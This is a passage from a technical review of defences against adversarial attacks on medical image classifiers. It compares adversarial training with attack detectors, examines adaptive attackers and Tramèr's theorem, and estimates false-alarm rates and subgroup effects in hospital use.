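min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)]

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct diagnosis and L is the error. The inner part finds the change δ that most increases the current classifier's error, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to reduce that error. Since the classifier keeps changing, the attack has to be repeated throughout training. On small everyday photographs, *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training* reports 10.8 hours for standard training and 43.4 hours for adversarial training.

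The retrained classifier can diagnose an attacked scan correctly without a doctor's help, but it gives no warning that someone has tampered with the scan.

### What adversarial training costs in accuracy

Dong and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 network in five ways to find diabetic retinopathy in fundus images. They then attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. Accuracy was as follows:

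| Training | Clean | Attack, ε = 1/255 | Attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% | 25.4% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 58.7% | 42.7% |
| PGD training | 58.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 49.2% |

The versions that did better on clean images tended to do worse under the strong attack. MART looks the steadiest, but steadiness alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that gave every patient the same answer would be immune to attack. With only two possible answers, MART's 55% accuracy is hardly better than guessing.

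In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) help explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images. They altered training images so that a classifier gave each one a randomly chosen label, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those labels. Many of the images would have looked mislabelled to a doctor, yet the new classifier reached 81.6% accuracy on clean chest X-rays and 59.2% on tissue slides, compared with 50% and 11% from guessing. The invisible patterns that attacks exploit are therefore useful for diagnosis, and adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore them.

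Retraining the classifiers lowered their accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points across five kinds of medical image, but raised their accuracy under AutoAttack from practically zero to between 57% and 74%. The retrained classifiers were also more accurate on images with blur, noise and similar faults for four of the five kinds. On retinal scans with such faults, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the figures may differ for full-size scans.

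The drawbacks of adversarial training also depend on the network. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) retrained five networks to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. It trained them with changes of up to 2/255 and tested them with changes of up to 4/255, using an automatically tuned version of PGD.

| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
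|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 12.7% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% |

ConvNeXt lost about five points on clean images and gained 61 under attack. EfficientNet-B2 ended up worse than a program that always answers "benign", which would be right about 55% of the time. The researchers trained each of the five networks only once, with the same settings, so better tuning might reduce the losses.

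Oddly, the retrained ResNet50 was also more accurate on images attacked with FGSM (82.7%) than on clean ones (60.2%). FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes to an image, so those changes can reveal the label. The network may have learned to classify the attacked images by those changes rather than by the lesion.

In other studies, adversarial training caused little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training on chest X-rays, with changes of up to 4/255, raised the AUC on clean images from 71.0% to 73.6%, perhaps because the small changes acted as extra training data. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) used CT images of a test object containing faint targets. Adversarial training cut the success rate of one type of attack to 7% without making the model worse at finding the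 targets. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained on attacked images and added a penalty whenever the predictions for the clean, attacked and otherwise altered versions of an image differed. They report high accuracy on clean mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images.

### Five detectors trained on one attack

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, by Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), tested both defences on the same cancer images. These showed 2,600 lung nodules on CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI scans. A VGG16 network classified each image by whether it showed a malignancy. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.4% for CT, 76.4% for mammograms and 92.4% for MRI.

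The researchers trained five detectors on clean images and copies altered with BIM. Two of them, ResNet50 and DenseNet-121, were networks that took the image itself as input. The other three were simpler classifiers that used deep features from a DenseNet-121. The table gives their accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, at perturbation sizes of 0.004 (about 1/255) and 0.008. Each cell lists the figures for FGSM, PGD and BIM, in that order.

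| Images | Detector | Changes up to 0.004 | Changes up to 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | ResNet | 99.3% / 100% / 99.2% | 99.3% / 100% / 99.3% |
| | DenseNet | 99.0% / 99.7% / 98.4% | 99.1% / 99.8% / 99.1% |
| | Logistic regression | 95.1% / 94.1% / 87.6% | 96.7% / 96.9% / 92.3% |
| | Random forest | 93.9% / 90.6% / 81.2% | 96.2% / 95.8% / 89.1% |
| | Support vector machine | 93.5% / 92.6% / 86.9% | 96.0% / 96.2% / 91.4% |
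| Mammogram | ResNet | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| | DenseNet | 99.7% / 99.9% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| | Logistic regression | 70.4% / 75.6% / 69.8% | 83.8% / 84.2% / 83.0% |
| | Random forest | 58.8% / 67.1% / 61.7% | 67.7% / 78.9% / 75.9% |
| | Support vector machine | 67.9% / 74.4% / 68.7% | 81.0% / 82.0% / 80.6% |
| MRI | ResNet | 73.3% / 90.0% / 85.8% | 89.1% / 92.2% / 88.4% |
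| | DenseNet | 90.0% / 80.5% / 75.8% | 94.4% / 93.5% / 91.7% |
| | Logistic regression | 95.1% / 93.9% / 87.0% | 95.3% / 95.3% / 95.3% |
| | Random forest | 96.5% / 86.9% / 70.9% | 97.9% / 97.9% / 97.9% |
| | Support vector machine | 84.1% / 83.9% / 81.3% | 84.1% / 84.1% / 84.1% |

Training on BIM carried over well to the closely related FGSM and PGD attacks. The reported ranking, with the two networks highest and the random forest lowest, holds only for CT and mammograms. On MRI, logistic regression beat both networks in every test.

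On MRI at 0.008, each of the three simpler detectors scored the same against all three attacks. The most likely reason is that they caught every attacked scan and erred only on the clean scans, which were the same each time. If so, the support vector machine wrongly flagged about 32% of clean scans and the random forest about 4%.

Every detector got worse as the changes got smaller. Training on smaller changes helped up to a point, but when they were too small, the detector had too little to learn from. Joel and colleagues find it reassuring that very small changes are also less likely to alter the diagnosis. But in their MRI results, PGD at 0.004 cut the classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 7.7%. BIM is about as strong, and at that size the detectors were right on only 71% to 87% of scans.

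### Detection or retraining on the same images

Joel and colleagues then compared the ResNet detector with adversarial training, using BIM at 0.004. They scored each defence on clean images together with their attacked copies:

| Defence | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
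| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The researchers conclude that the two defences are about equally effective, but the scores measure different things. For detection, they removed every flagged image and scored the diagnoses of the rest, counting wrongly flagged clean images as errors. A perfect detector would therefore only match the classifier's accuracy on clean images, as the tested detector did on mammograms. The retrained classifier had to diagnose the attacked images as well.

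For 100 clean CT scans and their 100 attacked copies, detection would give roughly 75 right diagnoses and 25 wrong ones, and send about 100 scans to a doctor. The retrained classifier would give about 152 right diagnoses and 48 wrong ones, and send none. The scores of 75.6% and 75.8% don't show this difference. Detection is better if a doctor has time for the flagged scans; otherwise retraining is.

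The test may also have been easy for the retrained classifier. The paper describes one set of attacked images for all the defences. If those images came from attacks on the original classifier, the retrained one was never tested against an attack aimed at its own weaknesses.

On mammograms the detector made no mistakes, so the score of 70.4% for the two defences together is the retrained classifier's accuracy on clean mammograms. Retraining had lowered that accuracy by six points, and adding a detector could not restore it. On CT, where the detector was nearly perfect, the combined score suggests that retraining raised clean accuracy by about two points.

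On MRI, adding the detector lowered the retrained classifier's score from 87.9% to 80.0%. False alarms can explain little of this drop, because the detector's own score of 74.1% fits a detector that missed about 28% of attacks and flagged almost no clean scans. The retrained classifier was probably less accurate on clean MRI scans than on attacked ones, so removing most of the attacked ones lowered the average. If so, the detector did not make any diagnosis worse.

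A more recent comparison has a bigger problem, because it scores adversarial training on a task it isn't designed for. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Chahid, Chahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines a neural network with a random forest that reads image statistics, such as how much fine detail an X-ray contains. Against PGD at 0.006, the detector had an AUC of 91.9%, compared with 70.0% for an adversarially trained network. The detector's neural network alone reached 90.1%, so the image statistics added less than two points. These figures all measure how well a system tells attacked X-rays from clean ones. Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier respond to both in the same way, so its low score is not evidence against it. The paper doesn't report diagnostic accuracy for either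 system.

### A clean-only detector on a retrained classifier

Li, Pan and Zhu combined their clean-only Gaussian mixture detector with adversarial training. The classifier sorted retinal scans into three diseases and normal. Their system works as follows:

1. The classifier learns from 4,000 labelled scans and guesses the labels of another 1,000 unlabelled ones.
2. It trains on copies of both sets altered with FGSM, at strengths between 0.001 and 0.003. The extra scans help because adversarial training normally needs many labelled images.
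3. The detector rejects a new scan if its deep features are too unlike those of the 4,000 clean training scans, and the classifier diagnoses the rest.

The researchers argue that the detector and the retrained classifier handle different attacks. The detector should reject attacked scans with unusual features, while the classifier should correctly diagnose those that still resemble clean scans.

To compare systems, they defined an adversarial risk:

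risk = (clean scans misdiagnosed + clean scans rejected + attacked scans accepted and misdiagnosed) / N

The figures are consistent with N = 1,000, the number of clean test scans, each paired with an attacked copy. With this N, the highest possible risk is 2. The table includes a classifier trained with guided complement entropy (GCE), which pushes the classes further apart without using attacks.

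| Training | PGD strength | Accuracy on attacked scans | Risk without detector | Risk with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.005 | 11.5% | 0.965 | 0.892 |
| GCE | 0.005 | 0.3% | 1.057 | 0.713 |
| Adversarial | 0.005 | 42% | 0.647 | 0.634 |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled scans | 0.005 | 86.4% | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled scans | 0.01 | 17.5% | 0.912 | 0.450 |

At 0.005, nearly all of the reduction in risk came from retraining. The detector lowers the risk for each harmful attack it catches, but raises it by the same amount for each correctly diagnosed clean scan it rejects. Adding it reduced the risk from 0.223 to 0.215, a net gain of eight scans. If the detector caught 100 of the 136 attacks that fooled the classifier, it must also have rejected 92 clean scans that the classifier had got right.

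At 0.01, the attack was more than three times as strong as anything in training, and the retrained classifier failed on 825 of 1,000 attacked scans. The detector then cut the risk from 0.912 to 0.450, so it caught at least 462 of them. This is the strongest argument for combining the two defences, because retraining handled attacks somewhat stronger than those used in training and the detector caught many of the much stronger ones.

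The combination also lost little accuracy on clean scans before any were rejected. The risk figures imply that the retrained classifier misdiagnosed about 87 of 1,000 clean scans, compared with 80 for the standard one. But the risk measure gives a rejected clean scan the same weight as a missed disease, and it leaves out the work of reading the attacked scans that the detector rejects.

Li, Pan and Zhu also report that the detector's AUPR rose from 85.2% with standard training to 97.3% with their own. These scores are not comparable, because AUPR depends on the ratio of attacks to clean scans, which differed between the tests. The researchers tested each detector on 1,000 clean scans and only those attacks that fooled its classifier, which numbered 970 for the GCE classifier and 136 for the one retrained with unlabelled scans.

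Guessing gives an AUPR of 49% with 970 attacks and 12% with 136 if attacked scans are the positive class, or 51% and 88% if clean scans are. The paper does not specify which class is positive, so 97.3% could be far better than guessing or only modestly better. The attacks also differ, and those that can still fool a retrained classifier may disturb the features more, which would make them easier to detect.

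### Unseen attacks and combined defences

Results on unseen attacks depend heavily on how much the new attack differs from the one used in training. Watson and Al Moubayed's supervised SHAP detectors fell from near-perfect accuracy to between 46% and 65% when they were trained on PGD and tested on the Euclidean version of Carlini-Wagner, or the reverse. Ma and colleagues reported perfect transfer, but probably reused images and ran a version of Carlini-Wagner that resembles PGD.

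Results on everyday photographs also suggest that detectors transfer better between similar attacks. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on FGSM averaged 99.8% accuracy on other attacks that use the classifier's gradients.

A change in an attack's strength can hurt a detector as much as a change in the type of attack. *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* trained detectors on BIM at one strength and tested them on several attacks at various strengths. Three older detectors lost up to 27 points of accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. Joel and colleagues found the opposite on cancer images. Given these conflicting results, a hospital can't assume that a stronger attack will be easier to catch.

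A detector trained on a known attack is usually the best choice against that attack, as it was in Watson and Al Moubayed's X-ray experiments. Adversarial training makes more sense where software must give an answer without a doctor. A detector trained only on clean inputs adds the most when an attack goes well beyond what the classifier was trained on.

Retraining the classifier can also improve a detector. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that uses the margin between clean images and the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. Adversarial training widened that margin on everyday photographs, so the detector could catch more attacks with the same number of false alarms.

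Adversarial training could weaken detectors that rely on explanations. Mouton and colleagues compared maps of the pixels that mattered most to two classifiers of abdominal CT images. An attack changed the ordinary classifier's map markedly but left the adversarially trained classifier's map almost the same. If this single example is typical, a SHAP-based detector would have a much weaker signal to detect after retraining. It would mainly miss attacks that the retrained classifier could withstand, so there would be little harm to the diagnosis, but the tampering would go undiscovered.

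## What the results assume about the attacker

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from attacks designed to fool only the classifier. These results can show that a detector catches attacks it has not seen before, but they don't establish whether it would also catch an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector.

### Why catching unseen attacks is not enough

FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for changes that make the classifier wrong. These changes also leave traces, such as unusual deep features or scattered SHAP values, which the standard attacks aren't designed to hide. If a detector trained on PGD also catches Carlini-Wagner, both attacks leave traces it can detect. This doesn't show that every successful attack must leave such traces, and an adaptive attacker has a reason to look for one that doesn't.

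The claim about adaptive attackers also covers far more inputs than the tests do. If an attacker may change each pixel of a 224-by-224 greyscale X-ray by at most one brightness step out of 255, each pixel can go up, go down or stay the same, so the number of possible altered copies has about 24,000 digits. A test with ten attacks checks ten of those copies per X-ray, but a detector that stops every adaptive attacker must catch all the copies that fool the classifier. Many published detectors have failed when researchers tested them against attackers who knew the detector was there.

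Testing a detector on unseen attacks still represents one realistic attacker, someone who runs a standard attack without knowing the hospital has a detector. But a hospital can't rely on keeping its detector secret. Elnawawy and colleagues, for example, have published the code for ROAST, their method for choosing a detector's training data.

### Which medical studies tested an adaptive attacker

In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) built a detector for medical images and tested it against attackers with full knowledge of it. The table compares their study with four others.

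| Study | Tested on unseen attacks? | Tested on an adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Elnawawy and colleagues (ROAST) | Partly | No, they assume that the attacker is unaware of the detector |
| Watson and Al Moubayed (SHAP detectors) | Yes, on X-rays | No, they leave this to future work |
| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (noise test) | Partly, since attacks helped to set the noise level | No, but they claim resistance |
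| Wang and colleagues (RADAR) | Yes | Partly |
| Yao and colleagues (Medical Aegis) | Yes | Yes |

In the ROAST study, Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the patient's other data and keep an altered heart rate consistent with blood pressure, so that the reading looks plausible. But this attacker doesn't know that software is checking the readings and doesn't adapt to its score.

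Watson and Al Moubayed tested their approach on X-rays with two attacks, neither of which took the SHAP values into account. In their conclusion, they propose studying attacks that do, so their claim that the approach "generalises to any attack type" goes beyond the evidence.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska first argue that their noise test is as hard to evade as it is to make an attack that survives noise. Their conclusion goes further and claims "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", but they report no experiment that supports this. They also criticise the Mahalanobis detector for being vulnerable to adaptive attacks, though they did not test their own method against such attacks. Han and colleagues made adversarial heart tracings that survive noise, which is a reason to doubt the stronger claim.

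RADAR was tested against a harder attack, which Wang and colleagues designed to be less visible to detectors that, like RADAR, use autoencoders. Their reported detection rate of more than 90% includes this attack. However, the attack ignored entropy, which contributed the most to detection of RADAR's three scores. The test therefore shows how RADAR performs against an attacker who knows roughly what kind of detector is in use, but not its details.

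### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to judge claims about a detector without building an adaptive attack. It treats the detector and classifier as one system that either diagnoses a scan or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε on a clean scan x if it diagnoses x correctly and, for every altered copy within ε of x, either rejects the copy or diagnoses it correctly.

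Tramèr proved that such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose the new classifier receives a scan z, which may be a copy of x altered by up to ε/2. It works as follows:

1. Run the original system on z. If it gives a diagnosis, use that.
2. If it rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use the diagnosis for that image.
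3. If there is no such image, guess.

The first step is safe because z is within ε of x, and the system gives only correct diagnoses in that range. If the system rejects z, the search will always find an image that the system accepts, because x is one and is within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of x and its diagnosis is correct. The new classifier is robust on at least as many scans as the original system.

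The same reasoning applies to codes that protect messages from errors. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three flipped bits to turn 000 into 111, but can correct only one, by taking a majority vote.

The proof also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2. However, this detector may also reject correctly classified clean scans that lie close to a boundary between diagnoses.

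The search makes the new classifier extremely slow for images because there are so many possible copies to check. Tramèr argues that the result still matters, because nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make classifiers much more robust. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of training data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but the best classifier at the time reached only about 79% on new images with changes of up to 4/255. The classifier in the proof needs no more training data than the detector.

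If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than the best known one, either the detector amounts to an unrecognized breakthrough in classification, or it works less well against some untested attacks than against those in the test. The theorem doesn't establish which is true, but Tramèr considers the second more likely, especially for simple detectors.

To apply this check, Tramèr estimated the accuracy that each of 14 published detectors implied, by subtracting the rates of missed attacks, false alarms and ordinary classification errors from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the result was higher than the accuracy of the best classifiers at half the distance. They include the original versions of several detectors that researchers have since tried on medical data:

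| Detector | Images | Largest change (ε) | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Handwritten digits | 4.2 (Euclidean) | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | At least 67% | 54% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | At least 43% | 36% |

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. One tested adaptive attacks, but its results still implied an accuracy of at least 56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for the best classifier, so Tramèr suspects its attacks were too weak. The figures for the best classifiers date from around 2021, so newer classifiers may have narrowed some of the gaps.

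Defences with a mathematical guarantee show no such gap. On CIFAR-10, a detector guaranteed against changes of up to 8/255 reached 37%, and a classifier guaranteed against changes half as large reached 39%. This fits the idea that detectors can handle changes about twice as large as classifiers can.

The theorem requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one input to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The size of a visible patch does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not apply to patches. The number of changed entries in a coded patient record does meet it, and searching all nearby records can be practical. A record with 62 yes-or-no entries has only 1,954 versions that differ from it in at most two places, including the record itself. A detector that caught every harmful change of up to four entries could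 therefore be turned into a usable classifier that withstands changes of up to two.

### A detector trained against its own attackers

Medical Aegis provides the strongest evidence that a medical detector can withstand an adaptive attacker. Its first part, Cushion, compresses each image as a JPEG before classification, which removes some fine detail. Its second part, Shield, is a detector that reads the classifier's features at four depths and has a separate small network for each diagnosis.

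Yao and colleagues chose this design after measuring how far an attack could move the features of fundus images. With changes of up to 4/256 per pixel, the attack raised the average feature value by 7% near the start of the network and by 481% in the second-to-last layer. Strong JPEG compression cut the latter increase to 54%, even though the attack accounted for the compression. An attacker therefore has less freedom to change features in the early layers, and compression reduces that freedom further.

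To train Shield, the researchers attacked it repeatedly and taught it to recognise the results, allowing larger changes as training went on. They then tested it on fundus images and chest X-rays with two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They used four adaptive attacks, two of which had full access to Shield, and allowed changes of up to 16/256. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four attacks:

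| Images and network | Shield alone | Shield and Cushion |
|---|---|---|
| Fundus, ResNet-50 | 90.6–97.7% | 98.7–100% |
| Fundus, VGG-16 | 92.0–98.5% | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | 90.2–97.8% | 100% |
| Chest X-ray, VGG-16 | 91.0–99.0% | 99.7–100% |

The early layers mattered most. With VGG-16 on fundus images, Shield had an AUC of 99.9% against an attacker with full access when it read only the earliest of the four layers, but 41.9%, worse than guessing, when it read only the last. This is a concern for detectors that rely on late layers, including those of Ma and colleagues, who used the second-to-last.

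Medical Aegis did worse against one standard attack, the Euclidean version of Carlini-Wagner, than against the adaptive attacks. On fundus images, its AUC for this attack was 92.3% with ResNet-50 and 93.6% with VGG-16. Shield alone scored 97.7% and 97.0%, so adding compression made detection harder in this case. Yao and colleagues suspect that Shield may have adapted too closely to the attacks used in its training. Good results against several adaptive attacks therefore don't guarantee good results against other attacks.

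By Tramèr's check, if an AUC of 100% held for every possible attack up to 16/256, a slow classifier could be about as accurate on images altered by up to 8/256 as the ordinary classifier is on clean ones. The retrained classifiers in Dong and colleagues' study were right on less than half of fundus images at almost the same perturbation size. Those classifiers used a different network and were less accurate on clean images, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a stronger attack might get past Medical Aegis.

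The check is harder to apply to medical images than to everyday photographs, which have standard benchmarks. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues found in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that assessments of X-ray classifiers vary too much to provide such a benchmark. Without an agreed best result, it is hard to tell whether a detector's implied accuracy is implausible.

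Medical Aegis also lacks the main advantage of training only on clean images. Shield learns from adversarial images, so a hospital would have to attack its own detector to build it.

### Whether medical data limit the attacker

Attackers might have less freedom with medical data than with photographs, because an altered scan has to keep the texture of a real scan and an altered heart rate has to be possible. Ma and colleagues' high detection scores seem to support this, but those scores come from standard attacks.

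*On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging* (Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly. The Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD) measures how much two collections of scans differ in their radiomic features, which are measurements of texture, shape and brightness. In tests on seven medical datasets, *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) found that this distance could reveal attacks and their severity even when the changes were barely visible to people.

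Mahmoud and colleagues searched for changes that would shift a classifier's prediction while keeping the FRD low. They used particle swarm optimisation, which tries many candidate changes at once and moves them towards the best ones found so far. Across several medical imaging models, the search consistently failed to shift predictions meaningfully when they required an FRD of 0.05 or less. They conclude that radiomic realism sets an "intrinsic feasibility boundary" on attacks.

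The word "intrinsic" is too strong, because a failed search doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. The search did not use the classifier's gradients, which make attacks much more effective, so an attacker with full access to the classifier might succeed where it failed. The limit also restricts attackers only if hospitals enforce it by measuring radiomic features. The FRD was designed to compare collections of scans, so it might be better at spotting a tampered batch than a single altered X-ray.

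With patient records, however, realism did not hinder the attacker. The more realistic attack that Wang and colleagues used against RADAR needed smaller changes than the ordinary one. In one version, the average total change fell from 0.82 to 0.52. But their measure of realism was simple, and in that version the altered records as a group matched clean ones slightly less well than those from the ordinary attack did.

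Medical Aegis also provides little support for the idea that medical images restrict an attacker more than photographs do. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier detectors to how easily attacks can move the deep features of medical images, and the 2023 study by Yao, He and colleagues found that these features moved further than those of photographs. Medical images therefore seem to give an attacker more freedom than photographs do in the late layers. The early layers are more restrictive, but Yao and colleagues did not run the same test on photographs, so this may be a property of neural networks in general.

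## What the error rates would mean in a hospital

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, even when the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. Suppose a group of hospitals runs a million scans through the noise test of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, which flagged 94.8% of attacked scans and 3.0% of clean ones, and that attackers have altered one scan in 10,000. The test would flag about 95 of the 100 attacked scans and about 30,000 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only about 0.3% of the alarms would be real.

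The test would still be useful. If 100 scans in a million were attacked, it would accept about 970,000 scans, of which about five would be attacked. An accepted scan would therefore be about 19 times less likely to be adversarial than a scan picked at random. The problem is that nearly all of the roughly 30,000 scans it flagged would be false alarms.

For a detection rate d, a false-positive rate f and a share a of attacked scans, the share of alarms that are real is

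precision = d × a / [d × a + f × (1 − a)]

The table keeps d at 94.8% and a at one in 10,000, and changes only the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million scans | Share of alarms that are real | Alarms per real attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 30,000 | 0.3% | 317 |
| 0.9% | 9,000 | 1.0% | 96 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 2 |

The second row uses the lowest false-positive rate among Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's 36 results. The last two rows are probably too optimistic, because a stricter cut-off also misses more attacks, as ML-LOO's results on photographs showed.

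The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what the hospital does with an alarm. A hospital that takes 500 scans a day would get 15 false alarms a day at a false-positive rate of 3.0%, one every two days at 0.1%, and one every 20 days at 0.01%. If an alarm only sends the scan to a radiologist, 0.1% would be easy to manage, and even 3.0% might be acceptable where software reads most scans alone. If an alarm starts a security investigation, the false-positive rate should be close to the attack rate, here about 0.01%, so that roughly half the alarms are real.

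Small tests can't establish such a low rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean scans, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's chest X-ray test set had 624 images, so even with no false alarms, the true rate could have been about 0.5%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean scans, which a large hospital has in its archive, with no false alarms on any of them.

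### How often attacks happen

The attack rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, ten times as many attacks would make 3% of alarms real, and a tenth as many would make 0.03% real.

There is more evidence of opportunities for attack than of actual attacks. According to figures cited by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, more than 90% of healthcare institutions store images in a digital archive, many of these archives lack modern security features, and data breaches exposed nearly 50 million US patient records in 2022. But stealing a record is different from altering a scan, and they cite no case of someone using an adversarial scan against a working hospital. The fraud schemes that Finlayson and colleagues described were hypothetical. However, a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that attacks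 are rare.

Attacks might also come in clusters, which would make them easier to find. Suppose a clinic committing insurance fraud submits 1,000 scans, 50 of them altered. The noise test would flag about 76, compared with about 30 for an honest clinic, and chance alone would rarely push an honest clinic above 41. An insurer could learn more from each clinic's alarm rate than from any single alarm, but it would still have to rule out harmless causes of a high rate, such as an unusual scanner.

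### What else sets off a detector

Scans from different hospitals differ for many reasons unrelated to attacks. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* lists equipment, imaging settings, hospital procedures and patient populations among them. Software can make images from different sources look more alike, but the review cites work by Glocker and colleagues in which machine-learning models could still easily identify where the images came from. If a model can identify a scanner from its images, a detector that uses similar features can also respond to differences between scanners.

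Detectors that measure how unfamiliar a scan is are the most likely to react. The Mahalanobis detector was even introduced as a way to find both attacks and inputs from unfamiliar sources. The noise test reacts only when the classifier's prediction is unstable, so a new scanner would set it off mainly by moving predictions closer to the boundary between diagnoses. Compression could have opposite effects on different detectors because it removes fine detail, which might make a scan score as unfamiliar on one detector and unusually clean on another.

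The medical studies in the previous sections mostly took their clean test images from the same collections they used to build the detectors, so their false-positive rates don't include the effect of a new scanner or another hospital's processing. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested detectors on brain scans taken under consistent clinical conditions and fundus images from three different cameras. With the two convolutional networks, the false-positive rate was about twice as high on fundus images as on brain scans, but with the vision transformer it was almost the same on both. The increase may be due to the different cameras or to the fundus classifiers' lower accuracy.

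A simple calculation shows how sensitive a cut-off can be. Assume that the scores of clean scans follow a bell curve and that a new scanner raises them all by the same amount:

| False-positive rate on the old scanner | Scores rise by half a standard deviation | Scores rise by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 8.4% | 18.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.33% |

The stricter cut-off still produces far fewer false alarms, but the larger shift multiplies them by 33, compared with about six for the looser one. A hospital that had reached a false-alarm rate of 0.01% could lose most of that gain when it replaced a scanner. Resetting the cut-off on recent scans from each scanner would help, provided that few of those scans were adversarial. The shift may also be gradual, for example as patients get older, so the hospital would have to keep checking for it.

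A detector trained only on clean scans can't reliably tell an attacked scan from a genuine but unusual one. It has learned what is normal, and an attacked scan can be as far from normal as a scan of a rare disease. Training on examples of attacks can teach a detector the difference, but perhaps only for similar attacks. The recurrence-plot detector for signals is a partial exception, because random noise and attacks formed separate groups in its measurements on two datasets. In general, though, an input is adversarial because of how it was made, and its pixels are only indirect evidence of that.

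### Patients who get more than their share of errors

False alarms are more common on borderline scans. In Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's separate test on chest X-rays, the detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of the clean X-rays with predictions within 0.2 of the correct answer. Their figures imply a rate of about 7% for the 128 X-rays with predictions 0.2 to 0.5 away. Mild or early disease is more likely to produce a borderline prediction, so those patients could get several times as many false alarms as patients with clear-cut scans.

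If the training data include few patients with a certain disease, implant or body shape, their scans will look unfamiliar to the detector even when nobody has tampered with them. This may be why Watson and Al Moubayed's autoencoders made more errors on enlarged hearts. Choosing the training patients differently can help. ROAST did this and brought detection for its more vulnerable patients almost level with the rest.

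Very sick patients also have more scans. At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, a patient with 20 scans has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a chest that looks unusual on one scan is likely to look unusual on the others. Some patients would then trigger repeated false alarms while most triggered none, and staff might learn to ignore alarms for the patients whose scans are hardest to read.

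An overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of patients. Suppose a disease affects 2% of the population, and a detector wrongly flags 15% of scans from people with the disease and 2.8% of scans from everyone else. The overall rate is still about 3.0%. The US regulator, the FDA, makes the same point about diagnostic software in its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, and recommends analysing results by subgroup. It also says that data from a single site are generally not enough to judge whether the data represent the intended patients, and suggests using at least three geographically diverse US sites for clinical validation.

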